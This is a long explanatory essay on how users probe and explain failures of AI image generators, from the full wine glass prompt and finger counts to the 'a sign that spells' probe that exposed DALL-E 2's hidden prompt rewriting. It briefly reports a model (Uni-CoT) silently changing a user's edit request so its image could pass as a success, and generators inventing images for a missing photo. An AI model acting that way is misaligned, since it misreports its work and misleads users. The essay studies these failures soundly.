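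The blog also raises the possibility that OpenAI simply trained the new model on many pictures of brimming wine glasses. A user who tries only this famous prompt can't tell whether the model has learned about fullness in general or just this picture. Related prompts, such as one for a champagne flute of milk filled to the rim, would reveal more. The article instead reports a different test, a clock showing a requested time, which the new ChatGPT failed.

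People were still trying the wine glass prompt in 2026. In *Follow Up*, a post in an online group for people learning about AI, Wacht (2026) describes asking Google's Nano Banana 2 for a "full glass of wine" and getting a normal restaurant pour with space at the top. Another member advised being more prescriptive. Wacht then asked for wine right up to the brim, without overflowing or leaving any space, and the model produced that.

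Wacht concluded that the second result was "not luck" but "instruction design". That may be right, since the second prompt removed the ambiguity about what counts as full. But Wacht showed only one image from each prompt, and two images can differ because of the random seed alone. The first image also wasn't clearly a failure, so the pair is weak evidence of a limit in the model. It is somewhat better evidence that the model could draw a brimming glass.

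In August 2026 OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many AI models, included the test in a new set of visual challenges comparing the 39 image models it then offered. Thomas (2026) says in *Image Benchmarks* that the company wrote the prompts so that people could judge the results instantly by eye. The prompts cover seven kinds of difficulty, including counting, text, mirror reflections, negation and "improbable scenes", the category that contains the wine glass.

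The wording has become much more careful over time. The prompt in OpenRouter's *Media benchmarks* specifies an upright glass of white wine, filled level with the rim, on a plain table and seen straight on at eye level. Specifying the rim means a restaurant pour no longer counts as full, and the upright glass and eye-level view avoid angles that could make the level hard to judge. Visitors judge the images for themselves, and the page gives no success rate. It has no scoring rule, so it is not yet a benchmark in the researchers' sense.

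Others have made the test harder by combining it with a second one. Mew Design, which offers Google's Nano Banana Pro through its own design tool, promoted the model with an image from X of a brimming wine glass beside a clock showing 11:15. The picture is weak evidence of how often the model succeeds, because a company selling the model chose it.

### Why this failure and not another

The wine glass test is easy to share. A person can state it in one sentence and check the result in a second, without measuring anything or knowing how the model works. Most people can picture a full glass or pour one at home. The failure is also funny, and forum users joked that ChatGPT thought they had had enough. Part of the humor is that the same system can paint a convincing Renaissance portrait.

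*Improving Physical Object State Representation in Text-to-Image Generative Systems* (2025) shows in its appendix how commercial image generators fail on prompts about the state of an object, including a cup filled to the brim with hot coffee, a completely full egg carton and a hard drive full of stored files. The hard drive could never become a popular test, because a full one looks the same as an empty one. The coffee and the eggs would be about as easy to check as the wine, but neither became a famous test.

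Being easy to check isn't enough to make a failure spread. The wine glass test also had a popular video and a ready-made story about Hume, and people who repeated it got a new picture to post. This explanation is plausible but untested, because none of these sources compared failures that spread with failures that didn't. Still, a failure's fame is a poor guide to its importance. Other limits may matter more to users but never circulate because seeing them takes a ruler or an expert.

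### Restoring a photo that isn't there

A 2026 case spread instead because the results were frightening. Kris Kashtanova posted on X that ChatGPT produced strange images when a user asked it to restore a photo without attaching one. In the prompt, the user apologises for the photo's content, calls it extremely strange, forbids questions and explanations, and demands an image. People replied to the post with more pictures, many of them scary.

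In *ChatGPT and Gemini are 'restoring' blank images into creepy, unsettling nightmare-fuel*, Gangwar (2026) tested the prompt for the news site Android Authority in June and could not reproduce the original result. ChatGPT kept replying that there was no attachment, even when Gangwar insisted there was one. When Gangwar uploaded a blank white picture with the same prompt, ChatGPT "restored" it into disturbing scenes. Google's Gemini correctly returned the blank picture unchanged, but invented images when there was no attachment.

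| | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| No attachment | Pointed out that it was missing | Invented images |
| Blank white image | Invented images | Returned the blank image |

Someone who tested only with an attached file, or only without one, would have concluded that just one of the products had the problem, and would have blamed a different product in each case. Readers therefore learned more from Gangwar's small variation than they would have from more scary pictures.

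The table is not enough to establish a consistent difference between the two products. Gangwar describes only a handful of attempts, and Kashtanova had got images out of ChatGPT with no attachment, so the behaviour may vary between attempts or may have changed between the two tests.

The prompt may also account for some of the horror. It describes the missing photo as extremely strange, and a system with no other information could well draw something strange. Gangwar blamed the order to create an image together with the ban on questions. Both ideas are easy to test by removing one sentence of the prompt at a time. If the pictures become ordinary family snapshots without the apology, the wording made them creepy. If the system asks for the photo once the ban on questions is removed, the ban had stopped it from asking.

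*Visual Abstention in Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) tests models that both read and make images by giving them impossible edits. In one example, the request is to tilt "the second wine glass from the right" in a picture that contains only one wine glass.

The paper shows the text that three models produced before their images when asked to edit a second glass that did not exist. BAGEL's text repeated the request as though the glass existed. Uni-CoT's text changed the request to "the wine glass", which made the edit possible but was not what the user had asked for. A third model's text acknowledged the problem, but the model still produced an image, as the other two did. Uni-CoT's silent change is particularly misleading for someone testing what a generator can do, because the picture could pass for a successful edit.

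### Do people's workarounds work?

The simplest workaround is to tell the system what is wrong with the image and ask again. *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications* (Davis, 2025) tested this with 17 requests for unusual objects and bodies, giving ChatGPT three chances at each. In November 2024, 11 were still wrong after the third try. When Davis repeated the experiments in July 2025, after OpenAI had replaced the image generator, the results were far better, so the new model helped more with these requests than repeated corrections had.

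Another group of workarounds consists of words that people add to a prompt. Oppenlaender (2022), in *A Taxonomy of Prompt Modifiers for Text-To-Image Generation*, spent the last three months of 2021 following people who made AI art on Twitter, while also making 885 images with an early system called VQGAN-CLIP. The result was a list of six kinds of prompt modifier:

- **Subject terms** name what should be in the picture, such as "an old car in a meadow".
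- **Style modifiers** name a look or an artist.
- **Image prompts** supply a picture as a model for the subject or style.
- **Quality boosters** are meant to make the image better in general, such as "highly detailed".
- **Repeating terms** say the same thing more than once to strengthen it.
- **Magic terms** have nothing to do with the rest of the prompt and are there to produce a surprise.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues' "magic words", such as "8K", are mostly what Oppenlaender calls quality boosters. Oppenlaender uses "magic terms" differently, for terms whose effect is closer to random, so it makes little sense to ask whether they work.

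Oppenlaender also recorded some ways these words spread. Guides offered templates with slots for the medium, subject, artist, details and an image website. The free program Disco Diffusion came with a sample prompt, about a lighthouse in a sea of blood, that already included the artist Greg Rutkowski's name and "Trending on artstation", after a website where artists show their work. Beginners who edited the sample would have kept the phrase unless they deleted it. Many artists kept their prompts to themselves, especially if they were selling the images, so the words that circulated were not necessarily those the most successful people used.

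Pavlichenko and Ustalov (2022), in *Best Prompts for Text-to-Image Models and How to Find Them*, tested whether popular keywords make images more attractive. They took the 100 most common keywords from a Stable Diffusion channel on Discord and 60 plain descriptions of portraits, landscapes, animals and other subjects. For each description, they made four images with each set of keywords. Paid workers then compared two groups of four images and chose the more attractive one, without knowing which keywords had produced it.

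Trying every combination of 100 keywords would be impossible, so the researchers searched with a genetic algorithm, a method loosely modelled on breeding. It started with two sets, one empty and one containing the 15 most popular keywords. In each round, it took the two best sets, swapped a run of keywords between them, made a few random changes and sent the new set to the workers. After 56 sets, the researchers compared their average ranks, with 56 being the best possible. They repeated the comparison on 12 new descriptions to check that the winning set also worked beyond the first 60.

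| Keywords added | Average rank, original 60 descriptions | Average rank, 12 new descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 5.42 |
| The 15 most popular | 14.25 | 12.50 |
| Best set for the original 60 | 43.60 | 38.00 |

The popular keywords did help, but other combinations helped much more. The researchers estimated that the most important single keyword was "colorful background", rather than a favourite like "trending on artstation". This makes some sense, because a model can draw a colourful background but not a trend on a website. The estimate is rough, however, because it comes from 56 closely related sets, and the winning set still contained "trending on artstation". We also can't tell from the ranks how much better one set looked than another.

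The experiment tested a 2022 version of Stable Diffusion, so its results may not apply to newer models. The workers also judged only how attractive the pictures were, not whether they matched the request. A keyword could therefore have scored well even if it produced a half-full glass of wine when the user had asked for a full one.

Repetition did worse in another early test. *Investigating Prompt Engineering in Diffusion Models* (2022) compared images made with a word appearing once, twice, three times and five times, using the same seed so that only the words could change the picture. Repeating "minimalist" gradually emptied the background, and by five uses the subject had begun to change too. But repetition often had no effect, or one that had little to do with the word's meaning.

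*Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* still uses Oppenlaender's six kinds in 2026, but it also describes language models trained to add the detail automatically. In one approach, the model is trained on selected examples of good prompts, then trained further using another AI system's scores of the results. A user who adds "highly detailed" to a prompt may be duplicating what a rewriting system already does, and would have trouble telling which one improved the picture.

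### Asking for something to be left out

Many Stable Diffusion interfaces have a second text box for a negative prompt, where users list what they don't want, such as "blurry, extra fingers". People often imagine that the program crosses these things off. What it usually does is change the guidance formula, putting the estimate made with the negative prompt where the estimate without a prompt would go:

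final estimate = negative + s × (with − negative)

Rearranged, this is s × with − (s − 1) × negative. If s is 7.5, the setting Pavlichenko and Ustalov used, each step takes 7.5 times the estimate for the wanted picture and subtracts 6.5 times the estimate for the unwanted one. The system has no list of forbidden objects and does not check whether unwanted objects are gone.

A negative prompt can backfire. *VLM-Guided Adaptive Negative Prompting for Creative Generation* (2025) summarises a 2024 study by Ban and colleagues that found two effects. In the "inducing effect", the negative prompt pulls towards the unwanted object more strongly than the main prompt does, so the object appears because the user tried to exclude it. The "momentum effect" arises because the noise estimates at neighbouring steps are very similar, so a picture that has started to develop in one direction tends to continue.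 Together, these effects suggest how an unwanted object could enter the picture early and then be hard to remove. Users therefore can't assume that negative prompts are harmless, though these findings don't show that they usually fail.

Writing "without" in the main prompt is a different technique, and in one test it made matters worse. *Orthogonal Negative Guidance in Attention Feature Space for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) scored how well the model FLUX-dev kept an unwanted object out of its images, with higher scores being better. The original prompts scored 14.38, and adding "without" and the object's name lowered the score to 3.88. In some cases the object appeared only after the phrase was added. The paper's own method scored 86.88, so the model could produce images without these objects. Ordinary users can't get that result by rewording the prompt, because the method changes the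 computation inside the network.

*Negation without Confusion* (2026) tested several methods for getting image generators to follow expressions like "no" and "without". It used 480 prompts containing such expressions and four diffusion models, including Stable Diffusion and FLUX. Existing methods made the models follow the negation better but often lowered image quality. The paper's new method improved both.

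These results come from diffusion models whose internals researchers can modify, and they may not apply to the image generators in chat products. Wacht's successful wine prompt for Nano Banana 2 repeatedly used negation, as in "not to run over" and "not below the brim", and the model followed it at least once. Users can sometimes avoid negation by rephrasing, for example by asking for "an empty street" rather than "a street with no people". Other requests are harder to phrase without negation, including two from OpenRouter's August 2026 challenges, a zebra with no stripes and a Times Square with no advertising.

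## Are users right about why image generators fail?

People who recommend a workaround usually have a theory about why the model failed. The forum poster who described a wine glass but called it a beer mug was presumably trying to steer the model away from its usual pictures of wine. Even if such a theory is wrong about what happens inside the model, it can help users guess what else will fail.

*Perceptions and Realities of Text-to-Image Generation* reports an early survey by Oppenlaender and three colleagues, in which 35 visitors to a public research event at the University of Jyväskylä in Finland answered an online questionnaire about how image generators work. Thirteen (37%) described something like a search engine or database that finds existing images, and 11 (31%) described a system that mixes existing images. Eight (23%) had some understanding of the technology, and only four clearly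 separated training from generation. The groups overlap, since one answer could mention both searching and mixing.

One respondent imagined "some kind of huge photo library" with a descriptive word attached to each picture. Another thought the system might take a labelled photo of a vase on a table and swap the vase for a cat. A third suggested that the engine either searches the internet for the user's words or has already learned from internet images.

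The survey is small, and it is old for this field. *Text-to-Image Generation* (2023), an earlier paper about the survey, dates it to October 2022. Only 12 of the 35 people had ever used an image generator, and those 12 had written about 20 prompts each on average, so the answers are mostly guesses by people with little or no experience of these tools.

Newer studies of image generators are smaller still. In the tutorial study by Liu and colleagues, most of the 17 participants had used image generators. Ten described the tools as retrieving pictures, five through an online search and five from a stored collection. *Confrontation or Acceptance* (2024) describes interviews with 20 first-year art students. Eight believed that AI copies patches of its training pictures into a new work, an idea called "stitched corpses", while 12 believed that it learns patterns and imitates them. But 16 of the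 20 thought the picture appears directly, without repeated removal of noise. So at least eight students had a reasonable idea of how the models are trained but were wrong about how they generate a picture.

The larger survey evidence is about chatbots. ghost-in-the-weights, a user of the forum LessWrong, reports that in a Searchlight Institute survey of Americans, 45% thought a tool like ChatGPT looks up an exact answer in a database, and 21% thought it follows a script of prewritten responses. Mishra (2026), in *How do people think AI works?*, worries that people who think the answers come from a database may trust them too much. We can't tell what share of today's image generator users think the tools look up existing images, but researchers have found this kind of belief wherever they have asked about it.

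None of these studies asked people to use their theory to predict a failure. To judge how well each theory predicts failures, we therefore have to work out what it implies and compare that with what the models do.

### Looking up a stored picture

Image generators are too small to store anything like a copy of every picture they learn from, so the simplest theory, that the model fetches a stored picture that fits the prompt, can't be a general explanation. The version of Stable Diffusion studied in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) had 890 million weights and had learned from 160 million images, or five or six numbers per image. A single colour picture at the size generated in the study, 512 by 512 pixels, consists of about 786,000 numbers.

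The model does have room to store a few training images. Nasr and colleagues looked for them among the 350,000 training images with the most duplicates, where they were most likely to be. They used each image's caption as a prompt and generated 500 pictures from it with different seeds, 175 million in all. If at least ten of the 500 were nearly identical, the researchers suspected that the model had memorised an image, and they compared the result with the training images.

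A search designed to find as many memorised images as possible found 94 near-copies by a strict measure of distance between images, and 109 after the researchers also checked the likeliest candidates by eye. That is roughly one for every 3,200 captions. The prompt "Ann Graham Lotz", for example, produced an almost exact copy of the evangelist's Wikipedia profile picture. Most of the memorised images had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training data.

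The rate depends on the model. The researchers tried to recover the 1,000 most duplicated images from Google's Imagen, which had more weights and a smaller training set than Stable Diffusion, and succeeded with 23. They also recovered three of 500 unusual images that appeared only once in Imagen's training data, but none of 10,000 such images from Stable Diffusion. Both are early models, and removing duplicates before training would probably reduce copying.

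Training images also leave traces other than near-copies. In *GenAI Confessions* (2025), researchers gave image generators, including Midjourney v6, an existing picture to rework. The outputs stayed closer to the original when that picture had been in the training data.

The retrieval theory is right about only a small number of pictures, and it is a poor guide to failures. It correctly suggests that a much-copied logo or portrait may come back almost unchanged. But it also implies that the same prompt should keep returning the same picture, which users can disprove by running it again. And it can't easily explain the best-known failure, hands with the wrong number of fingers, because a photograph of a hand fetched from a library would nearly always have five.

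### Pasting pieces together

The collage theory has more support. In *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, Kamb and Ganguli (2024) set out to explain how small diffusion models can make new pictures at all.

Estimating the noise in a picture, as a diffusion model does, amounts to estimating the clean picture underneath. If the training set is finite, mathematics gives the best possible estimate:

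best estimate = p₁ × image₁ + p₂ × image₂ + p₃ × image₃ + …

The sum runs over every training image. Each p is the probability that the noisy picture started out as that image, so the p's add up to 1.

A network that always produced this best estimate could only copy its training images. If the starting noise happens to be slightly closer to image₂ than to the others, p₂ is a little higher, so the next step moves the picture towards image₂. This raises p₂ further, and the process continues until the picture has become image₂. A diffusion model can therefore make something new only because its network doesn't produce the best estimate exactly.

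Kamb and Ganguli identified two restrictions that make simple networks fall short in a useful way. Such a network calculates each pixel from a small window around it and applies the same rule everywhere, so it has no information about where the window is in the picture, apart from clues near the edges.

Under these restrictions, the best estimate comes from comparing each small window of the picture with small patches from anywhere in any training image, rather than comparing the whole picture with whole training images. Distant parts of the picture can then end up matching patches from different training images. Kamb and Ganguli call the result a patch mosaic. Every small area looks like some piece of the training data and fits with the areas next to it, but the picture as a whole may be unlike any training image.

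The simplest example has two training images, one all black and one all white. A perfect network could produce only those two images, but a network restricted to windows of three by three pixels can produce a huge number of black-and-white patterns, in which each pixel has the same colour as most of the pixels in the window around it.

Kamb and Ganguli then tested the theory on real networks they had trained on small pictures of handwritten digits, clothes, everyday objects and faces. They gave a network and their equations the same starting noise and compared the two images. For the best-matching type of network, the median agreement (r²) was about 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. The theory could predict individual pictures, including ones that looked nothing like the training images.

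This supports part of the collage theory, since the new pictures really are combinations of small pieces that resemble training data. It doesn't support retrieval. The equations need the training images to make their predictions, but the network arrives at nearly the same picture using only its weights. Nothing cuts out a piece of a stored picture and sticks it down. The pieces also become very small, less than about five pixels across in the late stages, so they are not the recognisable chunks of other artists' work that "stitched corpses" suggests. (Whether it is fair to train a model on artists' work without permission is a separate question, which doesn't depend on how the network combines what it learned.)

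The same account explains extra limbs. Early in generation the windows are large, and the network sets the rough layout. Later the windows shrink, and parts of the picture more than a few pixels apart develop without information about each other. An area at the bottom of a pair of trousers can become a leg even if two other areas are already becoming legs. Each leg looks fine in its own window, and no window is big enough to include all of them. The networks that Kamb and Ganguli trained on pictures of clothes produced trousers with three legs and tops with three arms, and the equations predicted these errors from the same starting noise.

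The same explanation might apply to extra fingers, since a finger beside another finger looks right in a small window whether it is the fourth or the sixth. But Kamb and Ganguli did not test hands, and most large image generators differ from their networks by using attention, a mechanism that lets distant parts of the picture affect each other directly. When Kamb and Ganguli compared their equations with a network that had attention, the typical agreement fell to 0.77, still much better than the 0.48 they got by assuming that the network copies whole training images. Attention often seemed to turn the patch mosaic into a more coherent object. The networks in these tests also didn't take written prompts, so the theory doesn't explain misread requests.

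The belief that generated images are collages is a fairly good guide to one kind of failure, in which every detail is convincing but the whole is impossible. Someone who believes it will sensibly count the legs on a table before using the picture. The belief is less helpful in other ways, since it suggests that the image should have visible seams, or that someone could find the source of each part by searching long enough.

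### Drawing only what was in the training data

O'Connor said the wine glass came out half full because the training data probably contained very few full ones. Many users go further and say that a model can draw only what it has been shown.

This is false if taken literally, and some of the best evidence comes from the models' mistakes. Kamb and Ganguli's networks learned from pictures of ordinary trousers, so the three-legged pairs they generated were new. A weaker version, that models have more trouble with unfamiliar things, is much more plausible. *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* (Aithal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which diffusion models failed to learn rare concepts, those with fewer than 10,000 examples in the training data.

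The strongest test of the weaker version is a benchmark from June 2026, presented in *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* (Lei, Pu and colleagues, 2026). The title refers to Bertrand Russell's story of a turkey that expects food whenever the farmer arrives, because he has always brought it, until the day he comes to kill it. The benchmark tests whether image generators similarly keep drawing the world as it usually looks after a prompt has changed the rules.

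The benchmark has 1,092 scenarios from physics, biology, chemistry, geography and sociology, each with three prompts:

1. The factual prompt follows the laws of the real world.
2. The explicit counterfactual prompt changes a law and describes what the result looks like.
3. The implicit counterfactual prompt changes the law and leaves the model to work out the result.

If the law were gravity, for instance, the first prompt might ask for an apple falling from a tree. The second might say that gravity now points upwards and the apple is flying into the sky. The third might mention only the change in gravity.

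Google's language model Gemini-3-Pro wrote 3,000 candidate scenarios, and five of the researchers reviewed them and kept about a third. Two judge models then scored each image from 0 to 1 by answering questions, mostly about whether the main subject followed the rule. The table gives average scores from one judge, Gemini-3-Pro, for seven of the 14 image models. The first three are closed models from Google, OpenAI and ByteDance, and anyone can download the others.

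| Model | Factual | Explicit counterfactual | Implicit counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| Seedream 5.0 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| FLUX.2-dev | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| BAGEL | 0.73 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

All 14 models scored lower when the prompt changed the rules, and lower again when they had to work out the result. The weaker version of the theory therefore predicts the direction of the scores correctly every time. The literal version does badly, because a model that could draw only familiar scenes should score far below 0.76 on pictures that contradict the laws of nature. (Fantasy art may have supplied a few of them.)

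The scores are averages of partial credit, so 0.76 doesn't mean that 76% of the pictures were right. The scoring also exaggerates the drop for weaker models, because if a model scored below 0.5 on the factual version of a scenario, both of its counterfactual scores for that scenario became zero, however good the pictures were. And the judge models were less reliable on the harder prompts. Lei and colleagues had two people rate 1,000 images, and the people agreed with each other at 0.85, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. On the counterfactual prompts, the judge models agreed with them at only 0.58 to 0.70. Small differences between models therefore mean little, but the gap between the closed and open models is large and appeared with both judges.

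Lei and colleagues suggest that a model's stronger knowledge of the normal world can interfere with drawing an abnormal one. They point to Qwen-Image, which did well for an open model on factual prompts but not on counterfactual ones. The full results don't fit this explanation well, since the four models with the highest factual scores were also the top four on both kinds of counterfactual prompt.

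Another experiment, with ten open models, comes closer to testing users' explanation. It used 113 pairs of things that rarely appear together, each matched with a common pair. The models scored 0.92 to 0.99 on the common pairs and 0.80 to 0.90 on the rare ones. Every model did worse on the rare pairs but still usually got them right.

The researchers also tested a method much like the beer mug trick, replacing the name of the key object or attribute in the explicit counterfactual prompts with a descriptive phrase. All ten models improved, which suggests that the name itself pulls the picture towards the learned default. The gains were small, from 0.01 to 0.09, so avoiding the name is worth trying but will often not be enough.

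Words that a model doesn't recognise may cause a different kind of default. *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) describes a search for prompts that make Midjourney fall back on "default images", and treats these images as signs of gaps in the model's vocabulary. A user who gets one might abandon an idea that the model could have drawn from a differently worded prompt.

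The half-full wine glass looks like a learned default, as the forum poster's "template" theory suggested. If most captioned photographs of wine show a normal pour, a model would learn a strong link between "wine glass" and "half full" and a weak one between "full" and the height of the liquid. This explanation fits the results from Lei and colleagues, but none of the studies here tested it on wine glasses. A test would count the glasses filled to the brim in a public training set, then train the same model with and without extra pictures of them. OpenAI's success with the glass in March 2025 doesn't show what caused the earlier failures, because the company replaced the whole image generator.

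"It has only seen half-full glasses" works well as a rule of thumb. Users can use it to look for failures where an object nearly always appears in one state and they want another. But it misleads people who assume it always holds and stop trying, since the models drew most of the rare pairs correctly.

### Too few pictures of hands

Users give several reasons for bad hands, including that the training data has too few good pictures of hands and that the model doesn't know what a hand is. Aithal and colleagues mention that researchers have blamed the complicated anatomy of hands and the fact that hands are often small or partly hidden in large image collections, for example because the person is holding a cup.

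To see whether clear pictures would solve the problem, Aithal and colleagues trained a diffusion model only on 5,000 high-quality photographs of hands against a white background. The model still drew hands with missing or extra fingers, sometimes as many as eight.

In *Counting Hallucinations in Diffusion Models*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured how often a model generates hands with the wrong number of fingers. They took a model trained on celebrity faces and trained it further on 5,050 photographs of hands, all showing five fingers. They then generated 5,050 hands and used a second program to count the fingers. Depending on the method used to remove the noise, 11% to 16% of the pictures had the wrong number, and another 2% to 18% were too malformed to count.

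Hidden or blurry hands in the training data therefore can't be the whole explanation. But a user who blames a shortage of hand pictures could still be partly right. Five thousand photographs is a tiny collection by the standards of commercial image generators, and in the simplest experiment by Aithal and colleagues, errors became rarer as the training data grew.

A simple experiment by Aithal and colleagues suggests one way image generators can fail. They trained a model on numbers close to 1, 2 or 3, and it sometimes produced numbers in the gaps, which never occurred in its training data. An ideal model would switch abruptly between moving a noisy value towards 1 and moving it towards 2. The network had learned a smoother switch, so some values got stuck in between. When the researchers replaced the network with the exact calculation, the in-between numbers disappeared.

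They call this mode interpolation, and found something similar with pictures. In one dataset, no image contained more than one square. The network's internal representations of some generated images lay between those for "square near the top" and "square near the bottom", and these images had two squares. An extra finger might arise in the same way, from a representation halfway between two positions of one finger. Aithal and colleagues present this as a hypothesis for large image generators. Their experiment with hands shows that the errors occur without bad training pictures, but doesn't directly show that interpolation caused them.

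Kamb and Ganguli's small windows are a second possible explanation, and both could be true. A result from Fu and colleagues fits the idea that information about the overall shape gets lost. They added simple silhouettes of the hands to a model's training data, but no extra photographs. With the faster methods of removing noise, the share of wrong finger counts fell from 13–16% to about 10–11%, and far fewer hands were malformed. However, the model's pictures scored lower overall on a standard measure of realism.

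A common workaround among Stable Diffusion users is to raise the number of steps in which the program removes noise, in the hope of a better picture. Fu and colleagues also found that, with one popular method, going from 25 steps to 100 cut the share of malformed hands from 18% to 11%, but the share with the wrong number of fingers rose slightly, from 13% to about 14.5%. They saw the same trends in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a general-purpose image generator.

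Judging from the experiments, a subject is likely to cause failures like these if it has several similar parts close together that must come to an exact number. This rule predicts the failures better than "too few pictures" does, since hands appear in an enormous number of photographs and by that theory should be among the easier subjects. The rule would also cover spiders' legs and guitar strings, though these studies didn't test them.

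### Numbers, lettering and understanding

Researchers have tested the shortage theory more directly for object counts. *Demystifying Numerosity in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes how three image models, the largest with 12 billion weights, were trained further on up to 100,000 artificial pictures made for the purpose. If the models had only lacked suitable examples, this should have fixed their counting, but they still produced exactly the right number less than 23% of the time. Using more than 5,000 pictures made the results worse, and larger models did not do consistently better. Longer training helped the models get close to the right number, but they still rarely produced it exactly.

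The paper concludes that the counting problem is built into the way diffusion models work. That conclusion goes further than the experiment supports, because the experiment gave extra training to three existing models and didn't train any from scratch. The results are still good evidence against the idea that a model would count properly if it were just trained on more pictures of five apples.

There is less evidence about why lettering fails than about the other failures in this section. The Reddit commenters who said that DALL-E had learned from images and not from text were half right. The model was trained on images with written captions, but learning what a caption describes is different from learning to spell. One plausible cause is that many image generators receive the prompt in chunks of several letters, so the network never gets the spelling directly. Another is that a small error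 like a misplaced stroke can make a word unreadable, whereas a tree with a misplaced branch still looks like a tree. Dixon-Luinenburg found that DALL-E 2 could reliably write "STOP" on a stop sign, which suggests that it had learned the look of the whole sign, as one would expect if it couldn't spell. But one word on one kind of sign isn't enough evidence to distinguish between these causes.

The remaining explanation, that the model doesn't understand what it is drawing, is hard to test because people rarely say what they mean by understanding. One possible meaning is that the model can't apply a rule. Lei and colleagues tested this on ten open models with 198 prompts that used simple symbols, so that drawing skill would matter less. Scores were low both when the prompt altered a rule (0.07 to 0.53) and when it followed the normal rule (0.19 to 0.61), and for several models the two scores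 were almost the same. The models' main trouble in this test was following any rule, familiar or not.

Users appear to go too far if they mean that nothing in the model distinguishes a good hand from a bad one. Aithal and colleagues tracked the model's estimate of the finished picture from step to step and found that it tended to fluctuate more when the hand came out wrong. By discarding the pictures with the most fluctuation, they could remove 80% of the faulty hands and keep 81% of the good ones. The generation process therefore contains some information about the error, even though the model still draws the hand wrong.

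"It doesn't understand" is too broad an explanation. It gives users a reason to expect failure from any prompt that involves a number or a rule, which would often have been correct for the open models in these tests. But it would also have led users to expect failure from the rare pairs, which the same models mostly drew correctly. "It can't count" is narrower and more useful, because a user can check it by asking for six apples and then seven.

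## What can users' probes reveal about hidden parts of a system?

A user who asks for six apples and gets seven learns that the product can miscount, but not whether the image model or prompt rewriting caused the error. In July 2022, however, users of DALL-E 2 discovered hidden prompt rewriting by entering an unfinished sentence as the prompt.

### The unfinished sign

On 18 July 2022, OpenAI announced in *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* that the model would produce more varied images of people. OpenAI applied a new technique "at the system level" when a prompt mentioned a person but not their race or gender, as in "firefighter". In OpenAI's own evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds with the technique. The company didn't explain how it worked.

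OpenAI could have retrained the model on a more balanced set of pictures, or left the model alone and added words to people's prompts without telling them. Either way, a user who asked for a firefighter would just see more varied firefighters.

Offert and Phan (2022), in *A Sign That Spells*, recount how the Twitter user Andy Baio found a way to tell these possibilities apart on the day of the announcement. Baio entered the unfinished prompt "a sign that spells". DALL-E 2 returned images of people holding signs with words such as "woman", "black", "Asian" and "Africa". Baio concluded that OpenAI was adding words about gender and race to some prompts.

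The test works because the system adds its extra words to the end of the prompt. If a user types "a firefighter" and the system adds "black", the word affects how the firefighter looks, but the user never sees it. If the user types "a person holding a sign that says", the same addition completes the sentence, and the word "black" can appear on the sign in the image. Retraining the model would not have put the word on the sign.

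Richard Zhang of Adobe Research got similar results, according to New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female' to some image* (2022). One unfinished prompt produced a Black woman with a sign reading "BLACK", and another produced a woman with a sign reading "FEMALE". A third, for a stick figure in front of a sign, produced a man with the caption "BLACK MALE". In each picture the person matched the writing, as expected if the added words affected both.

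The words were also legible, which was unusual because the model rendered text poorly. Jamie Simon of the University of California, Berkeley, told New Scientist that generated images rarely contained coherent text unless it was in the prompt.

A sceptic could still have suggested that the model had learned the words from photographs of protest signs. Users could have tested this by asking for "a Japanese man holding a sign that says". This prompt gives both race and gender, so under OpenAI's stated rule the system would have added nothing, and the telltale words should have disappeared. Users could also have compared pictures made with the original prompt before and after 18 July.

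The test can also miss prompt rewriting. If a system inserts "female" before "person" instead of adding it at the end of the prompt, the sentence about the sign stays unfinished and "female" probably won't appear on the sign. So a sign full of gibberish is not evidence that the prompt reached the model unchanged.

### What OpenAI documented

OpenAI soon confirmed the main point. A spokesperson told New Scientist that the company added a race and gender to "underspecified" prompts, "with weights based on the world's population".

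Users disagreed about what to make of this. In an OpenAI forum thread whose title begins with *DALLE*, one poster called changing people's prompts without their consent "quite immoral" and wanted OpenAI to improve the training data instead. Another reading was that DALL-E 2 had tended to draw "beautiful women" as white and now had "no default ethnicity".

Someone in the thread also pointed to images from the prompt "Mario as a real Italian man", in which the model had apparently changed an ethnicity the user stated. Such a change would go further than the rule OpenAI described, but these images are weaker evidence than the signs. The system may not have treated "Italian" as a race, or the model may just have drawn Mario badly. Another poster thought it was a poor example.

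OpenAI documented prompt rewriting much more fully for its next model. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* (October 2023) lists "Prompt Transformations" among the safeguards. ChatGPT adds detail to vague requests, removes the names of public figures, describes branded objects in generic terms and gives people specific attributes when the user has left them open. OpenAI calls this last step "grounding".

OpenAI also recorded ways that rewriting can go wrong. Early versions sometimes added people to scenes or gave human characteristics to nonhuman things. A word can also affect more than the person it describes. In one example, the prompt described a woman playing the violin next to a man playing the guitar, and gave only the man's race. When the prompt called the man Asian, the model tended to make the violinist Asian too, but "African" did not have the same effect. Rewriting also makes it harder for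 users to get a particular picture, as Jahani and colleagues' experiment with target images showed.

The spokesperson's statement directly confirms the conclusion about DALL-E 2. The system card supports it only indirectly because it covers DALL-E 3. In *Shining a Light on “Shadow Prompting”*, Salvaggio (2023) connects the two cases and argues that hidden rewriting makes these systems harder for outsiders to study.

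In an earlier probe, Salvaggio found that DALL-E 2 would draw "men kissing men" but not "women kissing women". Salvaggio inferred that OpenAI's measures against sexual images caused the difference, because sexualised pictures of women were so common in the training data. The refusal suggested a filter. If an assistant had quietly replaced the blocked request with a milder one, Salvaggio would have received a picture and might have blamed the image model for not matching the prompt.

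Testing a model through more than one interface can help users tell whether a limit comes from the model or from the product around it. OpenAI's outside testers used DALL-E 3 through both ChatGPT and the API, and the company notes that the two could give different results because their safeguards differed. A limit that appears in only one interface probably comes from the product.

### Did DALL-E 2 have a secret language?

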